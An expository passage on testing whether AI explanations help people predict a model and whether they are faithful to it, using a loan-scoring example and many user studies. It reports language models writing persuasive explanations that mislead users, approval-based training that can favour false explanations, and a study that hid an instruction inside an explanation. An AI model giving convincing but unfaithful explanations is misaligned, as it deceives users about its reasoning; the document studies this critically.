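In a harder version of the counterfactual test, the user has to find a change that reverses the decision, which is close to what a refused applicant has to do in real life. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, used this version with 340 people and two small neural networks, one that classified wines and one that classified mushrooms. Participants could change one attribute of each item. For wine, people who had learned the model through a list of weights succeeded in 43.6 per cent of attempts, compared with 26.8 per cent for people who had learned it through a decision tree.

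The tester can also ask the user to state the model's rule in her own words. She has to say how the model decides in general, not just restate the explanation as in the teach-back step of the feedback dialogue. Chromik and colleagues asked for 50 to 100 words. If the tester knows the true rule, two people can independently mark each answer against it. If not, the tester can work out what the stated rule predicts for some new inputs and compare those predictions with the model's outputs.

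### Measuring the gain

A raw score gives the explanation credit for anything the user already knew or guessed. The usual remedy is to subtract the accuracy that people reach without explanations:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

Suppose a user correctly predicts 12 of the model's 20 decisions without explanations and 15 of 20 with them. Her accuracy rises from 60 to 75 per cent, a gain of 15 percentage points. A negative gain would mean that the explanations had misled her. If she had predicted 19 correctly without explanations, the test could have shown a gain of at most 5 points.

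A gain of three answers from one person is weak evidence. Suppose she answered the same 20 questions twice, and the only change was that three wrong answers became right. If the explanations had no effect and each change was equally likely to go either way, all three would be improvements one time in eight. Averaging over many people gives stronger evidence. With 50 people in each of two groups, and a standard deviation of 20 points between people, the 95 per cent margin of error on the gain is about 8 points.

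The lender can test the same people before and after they see explanations, or compare separate groups. In Hase and Bansal's study, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples again with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. Testing the same people keeps differences between people from affecting the comparison, but their predictions could improve just from seeing the examples twice. Comparing randomly assigned groups avoids this problem but requires more participants.

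### Making sure the test measures the explanation

Users must predict what the model will do, even when they think the model is wrong. In a study of bird identification, *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) counted a prediction as correct if it matched the model's answer, even if the model had named the wrong bird. The lender's instructions should likewise ask what the lender would decide, because a participant who disapproves of the region penalty may otherwise give the decision she thinks is fair.

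The test must also hide the model's output, including any part of the explanation that reveals it. An attribution chart for the refused applicant adds up to 1, so anyone who knows that approval takes 5 points can tell the decision from the chart. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that used the same examples for the explanations and the test. In their own forward test, they used separate examples. Bin Rawshan and colleagues showed the weights during the test but hid the resulting contributions and total.

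A group that receives no explanations shows how much people improve through practice alone. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people to choose the best age for hypothetical Americans to start claiming Social Security, the public pension. During practice, one group received useful explanations, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another received empty ones, for example that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. A third group received none. Everyone then took a test without help.

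| Explanations in practice | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Empty | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Useful | 2.95 | 2.52 |

People who received no explanations (first row) improved slightly more than those who received empty ones. Without that comparison, the empty explanations would seem to have taught people something. The group with useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than the group with empty ones, but both groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent that gave them. The advantage of useful explanations over none was not quite significant for errors, but it was significant for the bonuses participants earned for accuracy. This study tested whether people had learned the task rather than how a model behaves, but a test of what people understand about a model also needs a group that receives no explanations.

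Finally, users should not be able to answer the test cases from prior knowledge. Most people know that lenders dislike missed payments, so they could predict many of the lender's decisions without reading an explanation. A better test case is someone with a clean record and an income of 40,000 who lives in region R, because most people would expect approval but the model refuses. Hase and Bansal made the model right on half of their forward-test cases and wrong on the other half, so a user who always gave the true answer would score 50 per cent. Bin Rawshan and colleagues replaced labels such as "poisonous" with "Type 1" and "Type 2". *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) left the class names visible and found that prior knowledge is also a problem when language models do the predicting.

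### What earlier tests found

With these controls, Hase and Bansal found clear gains in very few settings. They tested five explanation methods by collecting 2,166 predictions from 32 students about two models, one that judged film reviews and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. LIME, which approximates a model near one input with a simple weighted sum, raised students' accuracy on the income model by 11 points (margin of error about 9). A method that compared each input with a similar known example raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by 9.5 points, with a similar margin. The other results were compatible with no effect, but their margins were too wide to rule out moderate gains.

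The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the system had made its prediction. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that these ratings predicted correct answers. An explanation that combined several methods was among the highest rated but did not clearly improve the students' answers.

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, also found mixed results. Attributions and counterfactuals improved tested understanding in some studies, but in another, counterfactuals did no better than example images. The survey also cites a study in which explanations improved tested understanding but had no significant effect on how well people felt they understood, so the two measures can differ in either direction.

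In a more recent study of language models, explanations raised users' confidence much more than their accuracy. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people yes/no questions with GPT-4's answers and asked them to predict its answer to a modified version of each. When participants could also read GPT-4's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from .614 to .634. That is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations helped, but their results for human participants support at most a small benefit.

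The participants' comments help explain why. Participants did well when the explanation stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question. But some explanations led them to abandon a correct first guess. One participant read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some other workers, and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger.

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan et al., 2023) found that people better understood the stated content of explanations that seemed easy, but were also more often misled about things those explanations left open. A test should therefore include some questions that the explanation cannot answer, with "cannot tell" as an option, as that study did.

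### How correct an explanation must be

Researchers often score explanations by computing how closely they match the model, assuming that a better match helps people understand. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by giving 200 people explanations that were 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent correct.

Participants saw a wavy line and predicted whether an AI would label it Class A or Class B. Each line was a random curve with one added feature, a peak for Class A or a valley for Class B, which took up 15 per cent of its length. The random curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants could not easily find the feature by eye. In the fully correct condition, a heatmap centred on the feature showed where it was. In the others, Baer and colleagues shifted the highlighted region sideways so that it overlapped the feature by only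 85, 70 or 55 per cent. The highlight did not reveal the class, so participants still had to look at the shape of the line beneath it.

Each person saw only one level of correctness. They made 20 practice predictions, learning the AI's answer after each one, and then 20 test predictions without feedback. Guessing would give an accuracy of .500.

| Correctness | People | Mean test accuracy | Standard deviation | People who named the right pattern |
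|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70 and 55 per cent correctness than at 100. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive. The estimated drop was .066, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a drop of .148 to a rise of .017. Before the study, the researchers had chosen .10, or two more errors in 20 predictions, as the smallest drop they wanted to be able to rule out, and the interval includes it. A developer therefore cannot use the study to show whether 85 per cent is good enough.

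Between 70 and 55 per cent, the study ruled out a further drop of .10 in people's accuracy. Baer and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as a threshold, somewhere between 70 and 100 per cent, below which explanations stop helping. But people at 70 per cent were already close to guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

The averages also don't show the split between high and low scorers. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many others stayed near chance. When the explanations were only 70 or 55 per cent correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Lower correctness mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI.

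Some people who predicted well could not say what the AI was doing. Of the 23 high scorers who saw fully correct explanations, 12 named the right pattern, 9 named a wrong one, such as the line's overall trend, and 2 named none. The last 11 may have learned to react to the shape under the highlight without being able to describe it. Short written answers are also hard to mark, and the two markers initially disagreed on 27 of the 200. Naming the right pattern was a better sign of skill, since 12 of the 14 people who did so in this condition were high scorers. At 85 per cent correctness, only 8 of the 17 people who named it were high scorers.

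Participants' ratings of their own understanding fell much less than their accuracy as the explanations became less correct. With fully correct explanations, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70 and 55 per cent correctness, 40 and 37 per cent still agreed, although these groups did little better than guessing. Ratings correlated with performance when the explanations were fully correct (.28 to .43 across five rating questions), but most correlations in the other conditions were close to zero. Baer and colleagues had not planned this analysis as a formal test, so it needs repeating. If the result is confirmed, ratings are least informative when an explanation is partly wrong, which is when a lender would most need a warning.

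The study used synthetic curves and no real model, because the researchers fixed the AI's answers when they created the curves. This let them set correctness exactly, but real explanation methods make other kinds of errors besides a sideways shift, and real models rarely follow such a simple rule. The study also had no group without explanations, so it cannot measure how much any of the explanations helped. It also cannot show whether the 70 per cent explanations merely failed to help or drew people's attention away from the right place.

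### What a pass or a fail means

If users predict the model's decisions clearly better with an explanation than without it, they have learned something about how the model behaves on cases like those in the test. They may still be unable to state its rule, like some high scorers in the study by Baer and colleagues. The explanation may even be false, if the test cases cannot expose the error. Suppose the lender's test cases are all people with an income of 40,000 who either live in region R and have missed a payment, or live elsewhere and have clean records. The model refuses everyone in the first group and approves everyone in the second. A reader of Explanation A would predict every decision correctly, because missed payments and region R always occur together in the test. Adding people in region R with clean records would expose the error.

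A failed test is harder to interpret than a passed one, because the explanation may be unclear, false or incomplete, or the user may have been inattentive or found the task too hard. In the study by Baer and colleagues, 28 of the 51 people with fully correct explanations got fewer than 16 predictions right, so a low score does not show that an explanation is false. To narrow down the cause, the tester can check whether the user's prediction matches what the explanation implies, and then whether what the explanation implies matches what the model does.

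| Explanation and change | User predicts | Explanation implies | Model decides | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no missed payment | Approval | Approval | Refusal | The explanation is false |
| C (the formula), no missed payment | Approval | Refusal | Refusal | The user could not apply the explanation |
| D, address outside region R | Refusal | Nothing | Approval | The explanation does not cover the case |

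Clearer wording could help the reader of Explanation C, but it would only make the reader of Explanation A more confident in a wrong prediction.

The same comparison can separate a group's errors by source. Bin Rawshan and colleagues chose test cases so that their explanations gave the model's answer 90 per cent of the time. A user who followed an explanation perfectly would have scored 90 per cent. People who could see the decision tree for the mushroom model scored 78.7 per cent. About half of their shortfall from a perfect score therefore came from the explanation's errors, and the rest from difficulty in using the explanation. Ordinary users may have more difficulty, because the researchers had excluded 300 other people who failed a comprehension check.

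## Why a satisfied user does not show that the explanation is true of the model

A refused applicant can read Explanation A (she missed a payment), restate it correctly, say that it answered her question and give it the highest rating. The explanation is still false, because the lender would have refused her even if she had never missed a payment. Her answers cannot reveal the error, because whether the explanation is true depends on how the model treats other applications, and she has seen its decision on only one.

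### Two lenders and one applicant

Suppose a second lender ignores region and takes off 7 points for each missed payment:

score = 2 × (income in tens of thousands) − 7 × (number of missed payments)

The second lender, like the first, approves any score of 5 or more. The applicant earns 40,000, has missed one payment and lives in region R, so she scores 8 − 7 = 1. The first lender gave her the same score, but the two lenders would treat some changed applications differently.

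| Application | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 1, refusal | 1, refusal |
| No missed payment | 4, refusal | 8, approval |
| Address outside region R | 5, approval | 1, refusal |
| Income of 60,000 | 5, approval | 5, approval |

Explanation A is true only of the second lender, which would have approved her with a clean record. Explanation B (the address is in region R) is true only of the first.

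The applicant judges an explanation by her application, the decision, the explanation itself and what she already believes about lenders:

reaction = f(application, decision, explanation, beliefs)

If both lenders send her Explanation A, she reacts to both in the same way. A lender's formula affects her reaction only through the decision, and both formulas lead to a refusal.

Bayes' rule shows how little her acceptance is worth as evidence:

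odds that A is true, given that she accepts it = odds beforehand × P(she accepts A if it is true) / P(she accepts A if it is false)

The two probabilities are equal, so the odds do not change. If an auditor thought it equally likely that the applicant had dealt with either lender, he should still think so after reading her glowing review. A hundred such reviews from people with the same record would not help him either.

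Users' beliefs can still make acceptance a rough guide to the truth. If most lenders resemble the second one and applicants know this, the explanations applicants accept will tend to be true. But acceptance is then only as reliable as what users already know about the model, and people often ask for an explanation because they know little. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argue that people cannot judge faithfulness because anyone who understood the model would not need the explanation. Under the two-lender argument, which is more modest, someone who knows part of a model's behaviour could still catch some false explanations.

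A user's dissatisfaction does not show that an explanation is false, either. An applicant who finds Explanation B outrageous may refuse to believe it, although it is true of the first lender. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, discuss text classifiers in which one component selects words and a second decides from those words alone. Highlighting the selected words shows exactly what the second component received. But the first component could encode its own decision in the position of the highlights, or by selecting commas for one class and full stops for another. A reader would then dismiss a true explanation as nonsense. A separate program given only the positions of the highlights predicted one such system's decisions on film reviews 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The positions therefore contained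 information about the decision, although this does not prove that the system used it.

### When a user's reaction does carry information

The argument is weaker if the user sees more of the model's decisions. Suppose the applicant has a neighbour in region R with the same income and a clean record. The first lender would refuse him and the second would approve him. If she learns that he was refused, she has good reason to doubt Explanation A, so her reaction now depends on which formula the lender uses.

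Additional cases help only if the two formulas disagree about them. Among people who earn 40,000 and have missed at most one payment, the lenders disagree about those inside region R with no missed payments and those outside it with one. Both lenders approve everyone who earns 60,000 and has missed at most one payment, so an applicant could not tell from those cases alone which lender she was dealing with, however many she collected.

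Trying inputs is quicker than waiting for informative cases. If the lender offered an online form that reran the model on changed applications, the applicant could find out whether Explanation A was true by entering a clean record once. The evidence would then be the model's output, and her opinion would matter only as a sign that she had looked at it.

Feedback would help in a similar way. If people learned after each decision whether the explanation had been correct, they could stop believing a lender that had often misled them. But a loan applicant usually receives only one decision and one explanation, and nobody tells her later whether the explanation was correct.

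### The dermatology trials

Few experiments test whether people can recognise an explanation that is false of the model. Most measure whether people accept the AI's answer. An applicant who is told that a missed payment caused her refusal can believe this and still think the refusal was wrong, or accept the refusal as fair without believing the reason. Studies of acceptance are still relevant because they show how much an explanation can influence people even when it doesn't reliably indicate whether the AI is right. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), for example, found that explanations increased people's reliance on an AI's recommendations even when the AI was wrong.

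In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect separately for lay people and physicians. Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, reports in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026.

In the first trial, 623 people without medical training looked at photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma, which is a dangerous cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, half of light skin and half of dark. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI, an image classifier they had trained, was right about ten and wrong about two. They randomly assigned each person one of four displays:

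- the diagnosis and the classifier's confidence;
- the diagnosis with a heatmap of the image regions that contributed to it;
- the diagnosis with similar images that had the same label;
- the diagnosis with a written explanation from a language model.

They also varied whether people made their own diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's. The AI's help raised average accuracy from 69.7 to 75.8 per cent. The table shows the change in accuracy for each display, in percentage points.

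| Display | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations produced both the largest gain when the AI was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. They had an overall advantage because the AI was right five times out of six. Compared with showing confidence alone, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted a further 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, written explanations would do more harm than good compared with showing confidence alone once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58 per cent.

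The language model was GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that can read images and is now several generations old. The researchers sent it a diagnosis that the classifier had already made and asked it to explain that diagnosis. Nobody tested whether its reasons were the classifier's reasons, but people still followed the diagnosis more often.

Three dermatologists rated every explanation from 1 to 5 for correctness (how accurate it was, given the image) and informativeness (how much it could support a diagnosis). Their agreement was only fair to moderate, with kappa values of 0.42 and 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers classed an explanation as high quality if it averaged at least 3 on both. When the AI was right, lay people benefited more from written explanations than from the other kinds. This advantage was larger among low-quality explanations, at about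 12 points over heatmaps and 9 over similar images. Lay people therefore did not trust only the explanations that dermatologists thought were good. The dermatologists compared the explanations with the photographs and not with the classifier, so even a high rating did not mean that an explanation was true of the model.

GPT-4V rarely invented a symptom in its misleading explanations. More often, it applied a loose criterion to an ambiguous feature. In one case, the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the error by writing that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Zewe reports in an MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

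In the second trial, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, which could show any of 34 conditions. On average, the AI was right in about 79 per cent of cases. The physicians' first diagnosis was correct 11.5 per cent of the time without the AI, and its help raised that by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever display they saw.

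Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected the physicians, who could compare an explanation with what they already knew. However, the physicians were so rarely right on their own that wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. The 320 medical students who did the same task are a better comparison. More of the students than of the physicians were right only when the AI was right, which suggests that experience does help.

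Written explanations helped the physicians least, adding 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the diagnosis and confidence alone. Zewe reports that physicians performed best without an explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.268). Written explanations did strengthen the correlation between the physicians' confidence and their accuracy, from 0.08 without AI to 0.49.

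The physicians could be persuaded too. When they saw the AI's diagnosis and a written explanation before forming their own view, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 points. With roughly 19 physicians in each condition, that is about four people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The physicians also worked only from photographs, without a medical history or an examination. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone. A newer model or a more cautious prompt could therefore produce different figures.

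### Empty and bogus explanations

Researchers can test the effect of an explanation's mere presence by giving people one with no useful content. Psychologists call these explanations placebic. The idea dates from a 1978 study by Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found that people accept uninformative reasons for small inconveniences.

Shymanski and colleagues review several later studies of AI systems. In one, people who used a system that recommended healthy choices trusted it more when it gave a reason, and an empty reason increased trust as much as a real one. In another, empty explanations strongly increased people's agreement with a classifier. But a third study found that empty explanations increased trust only when people thought a human had written them, and a fourth found that people's confidence differed between meaningful and meaningless heatmaps.

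In the experiment on Social Security, empty and useful explanations satisfied people equally. People who made smaller errors in the final test gave higher ratings to the practice session and to the explanations' helpfulness (correlations with error of −0.39 and −0.32, respectively). Users may thus credit an explanation for their own success or blame it for their failure.

Unlike an empty explanation, a bogus one gives specific reasons, but they have nothing to do with the model. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) tested such explanations with songs from the Eurovision Song Contest. Eighty people heard excerpts from ten songs, read the lyrics and guessed whether each song had come first or last. They then saw predictions presented as an AI's and could change their guesses. The researchers had generated these predictions without an AI, using each person's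 guesses to make them right half the time and often contradict the person. For 40 of the participants, ChatGPT also wrote a reason for each prediction, based on a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

Seven of the 40 people who read bogus explanations changed at least one guess to match the AI, compared with ten of the 40 who saw only predictions. That difference could easily be chance, and the average rate of switching was 8 per cent in both groups, so the study does not show that bogus explanations reduce reliance. The people who read them still reported slightly more trust in the AI (a median of −0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with −0.55 in the other group), though only 31 people completed that questionnaire.

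Unlike most of these studies, this one also asked what people thought of the explanations. Of the 23 who answered, only two called them implausible. Some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery or the tempo. The participants had read that the AI received only the artist, country and lyrics, but none of them pointed out the discrepancy. One person noticed that explanations for different songs contradicted each other, a clue that nobody could have found by reading a single explanation.

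People may also approve of an explanation they have barely read. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict whether university students would finish their degrees or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. In some versions, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87 per cent of those tested missed it. The researchers later judged that they had hidden it too well, and it appeared in an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. People spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them, so users who like a decision are likely to be particularly poor at checking its explanation.

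The format mattered too. The explanations all showed how much each fact about a student had counted, using a text, a bar chart or highlights in a table. When the AI disagreed with someone's first choice, the odds of switching to its answer were 6.5 times as high with a text as with no explanation, and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart. Highlights made no significant difference. Some of this may be because the texts and charts were tested in a second round, with a different AI of the same accuracy.

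Among people with no experience of AI, those who read a text switched to the AI's answer in 77 per cent of the cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, and in 73 per cent of the cases where the reverse was true. The texts made them much more willing to follow the AI but hardly helped them decide when to follow it.

### Explanations that help people catch errors

Some explanations help people judge an answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found opposite results on two kinds of problem. In one experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles first alone, then after seeing an AI's answer, and finally after seeing an explanation of that answer.

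| Stage | Accuracy (per cent) | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0 | 3.66 |
| With the AI's answer | 49.8 | 3.61 |
| With the answer and an explanation | 48.8 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made the students more accurate, while the explanation only made them more confident.

In another experiment, 80 students answered argument-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers chose questions so that the model answered about 60 per cent correctly. Students who saw only its answer scored 48.5 per cent, while those who also read its explanation scored 72.5 per cent, well above the model's own score. Students given explanations accepted more of its correct answers and corrected 47.5 per cent of its wrong ones, compared with 27.5 per cent without explanations.

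The two experiments used different models and different kinds of explanation, so they cannot show why the results differed. One possible reason is that an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument about it, so she can compare each step with the text and find the one that fails. A refused applicant who is told "you missed a payment" cannot check that explanation against the lender's formula, because the formula is not in her letter.

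Even an explanation that helps people catch wrong answers can be false of the model. A valid argument for an LSAT answer shows that the answer is right, whether or not GPT-5 reached it that way. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show which words had mattered to the model.

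Another way to help people judge an answer is to show them the case against it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school but could rarely solve the problems. Each saw eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each was correct. The five groups had about 25 people each.

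| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers (per cent) | Accepted wrong answers (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7 | 46.9 |

Arguments for the answer made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. With arguments on both sides, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with no explanation. Palod and colleagues conclude that this was the only kind of explanation that improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures do not show that it was the only one. The summary also led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and people who saw the full reasoning were as accurate overall (60.4 per cent) as those who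 saw both sides.

The differences are also small for a study of this size. Each figure is based on about 100 judgments, so the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 14 points. The drop in accepted wrong answers from 54.2 to 46.9 per cent is within that margin, and the paper reports no significance tests. Showing both sides is promising but needs a larger trial.

The study's ratings relate more directly to whether people believed the explanations. Participants said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes most often, 83 per cent of the time, for the one-sided arguments. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote those arguments afterwards, when told to explain why the answer was correct. Participants said yes only 56.5 per cent of the time for the reasoning R1 wrote before answering. That reasoning may not be faithful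 either, but at least it came from the model that produced the answer. A developer choosing between the two by this rating would have picked the explanation with no connection to R1's working.

### Tuning on user approval

Developers often train language models on people's approval of the models' replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If a lender trained the model that writes its explanations this way, applicants' ratings would shape future explanations as well as measure current ones.

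Suppose the writer starts by sending Explanations A and B equally often to applicants like the one from region R. Ninety per cent of them approve of A, which is familiar, and 60 per cent approve of B, which many find unfair. A common form of this training rewards approval but penalises the writer for moving too far from its original behaviour. Its ideal result is

new probability of an explanation ∝ old probability × e^(approval/β)

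where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. With β at 0.1, A becomes e³, or about 20, times as likely as B. The writer would then send A about 95 per cent of the time.

Average approval rises from 75 to 89 per cent at both lenders, because applicants who see the same decision and explanation give the same ratings. But the share of true explanations falls from 50 to 5 per cent at the first lender and rises from 50 to 95 per cent at the second, so a manager who watched only the approval rate could not tell which lender's explanations had become less true.

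Training on approval would favour true explanations if applicants preferred them, but the available evidence suggests that people often cannot tell which explanations are true. Language models can also write misleading explanations that people would approve of. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) found that models asked to justify a wrong answer could make it look correct, often by reframing the question or selecting favourable details. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations could be more persuasive than accurate ones.

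These findings do not show that training on approval caused the problem. Palod and colleagues suspect that it made the one-sided arguments in their study persuasive, but they did not compare models with and without this training. A direct test would be to train copies of the same explanation-writing model on different rewards, then check their explanations against the model being explained.

The lender could avoid the problem in the example by making the reward depend on its formula. Before counting an applicant's approval, it would rerun the model with the change the explanation implies, and give no reward if the decision stayed the same. At the first lender, Explanation A would then get a reward of 0 and B would get 0.6. At the second, A would get 0.9 and B would get 0. Training on the same applicants' ratings would teach the first lender's writer to give Explanation B and the second's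 to give Explanation A.

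## Testing the explanation against the model

Users' reactions cannot settle whether Explanation A (she missed a payment) is true, but a few runs of the lender's model can. The test has four steps:

1. Restate the explanation as a rule that predicts an output for each input.
2. Choose inputs close to the one the user asked about.
3. Run the model on each of them.
4. Count how often the rule's prediction equals the model's output.

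The share of matches is the explanation's agreement score:

agreement = (1/n) × Σ [e(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

where x₁ to xₙ are the test inputs, e(x) is the output the explanation predicts for x, f(x) is the model's output, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

The tester first has to decide what the explanation means. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that most explanations leave this open. For example, a list of important features may mean that the output depends on those features or that those features alone are enough to produce it.

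Suppose the tester reads Explanation A as "refuse if any payment was missed, otherwise approve" and Explanation B as "refuse if the address is in region R, otherwise approve". She then varies missed payments and region at each of two income levels.

| Income | Missed payments | In region R | Score | Model | A predicts | B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 0 | No | 8 | Approval | Approval | Approval |
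| 40,000 | 0 | Yes | 4 | Refusal | Approval | Refusal |
| 40,000 | 1 | No | 5 | Approval | Refusal | Approval |
| 40,000 | 1 | Yes | 1 | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| 50,000 | 0 | No | 10 | Approval | Approval | Approval |
| 50,000 | 0 | Yes | 6 | Approval | Approval | Refusal |
| 50,000 | 1 | No | 7 | Approval | Refusal | Approval |
| 50,000 | 1 | Yes | 3 | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |

At an income of 40,000, A matches two of the four cases and B matches all four. At 50,000, each matches three. Over all eight cases, A matches five and B matches seven.

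### Choosing the test inputs

A tester who used only the cases at 50,000 would rate the two explanations equally. For the refused applicant, who earns 40,000, B is clearly better. At 60,000 the model approves all four combinations, so each rule matches the model on only two. B therefore describes how the lender treats people like this applicant, but fails as a general account of the model. An agreement score means little unless the tester also reports which inputs it covers.

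The test also needs a baseline. A rule that approved everyone would match five of the eight cases, as many as A, so A's score of 62.5 per cent is no evidence that the missed payment explains the model's decisions.

Mayne and colleagues describe several ways to choose test inputs badly. Changing only one feature at a time cannot show how features work together. Random changes may produce nonsense, such as a self-contradictory medical record. If the inputs are too far from the original, the test may depend on things the explanation never covered. In one example, a model justifies its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. Predicting whether it would also answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill requires knowing what weight it would give for the bill. Mayne and colleagues avoided most of these problems by using real records that differed from the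 original in at most two features. In other tests, a domain expert may have to decide which inputs are realistic.

A language model's answers vary, so the tester has to run each input many times. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran each prompt 30 times. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 model was explaining a short program with a function called randomNum, whose parameters were named "max" and "min". It wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but the code returns values from 2 to 11. One explanation was that the parameter names had caused the error. When the researchers' software renamed them "a" and "b", the error rate fell from 26 in 30 to 1 in 30.

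An AI agent proposed and ran 5 to 15 of these experiments for each odd behaviour, at about one or two dollars per investigation. To turn the results into test questions, Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as changing the behaviour if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by 15 points or less. They did not assume the agent's written explanations were correct, since an explanation can fit all the experiments and still leave out an important cause. They also limit their claims to behaviour. The renaming experiment shows that the names affected Gemma's answer, but it doesn't show what Gemma did with them.

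### Removing and restoring features

A feature attribution ranks features without directly predicting a decision, so testers usually check it by removing features. In a deletion test, they replace the features in order, starting with the most important, and record how quickly the model's score for its original output falls. An insertion test starts from an empty input and restores the features in the same order, and if the ranking is good, the original output should return quickly.

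Two related measures, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces to work by DeYoung and colleagues, apply to a short list of features:

comprehensiveness = support for the output − support without the listed features

sufficiency = support for the output − support with only the listed features

A good list should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

The lender's formula needs a value for every feature, so a tester who removes one value must replace it with another, and her choice of replacement can determine the result. To test whether one fact about the refused applicant is enough for a refusal, she could keep that fact and take every other value from a reference applicant who has a clean record and lives outside region R.

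| Income of the reference applicant | Score with only the missed payment kept | Score with only region R kept | Enough for a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a blank form) | −3 | −4 | Either fact |
| 40,000 | 5 | 4 | Only the region |
| 50,000 | 7 | 6 | Neither fact |

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (*Back to the Baseline*, 2025) found the same problem in image classifiers. They used the deletion test to rank more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, replacing the removed pixels with zeros, averages, noise and other fillers. The ranking depended heavily on which filler they used.

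They also proved that this happens even in linear models, which are weighted sums like the lender's formula. The best methods rank features by weight times value when the tester replaces features with zero, and by weight alone when she adds random noise instead. Both rankings describe the formula correctly, but they place the refused applicant's income differently. It would come first by weight times value, because it contributes 8 points, and last by weight, because one unit of it adds only 2.

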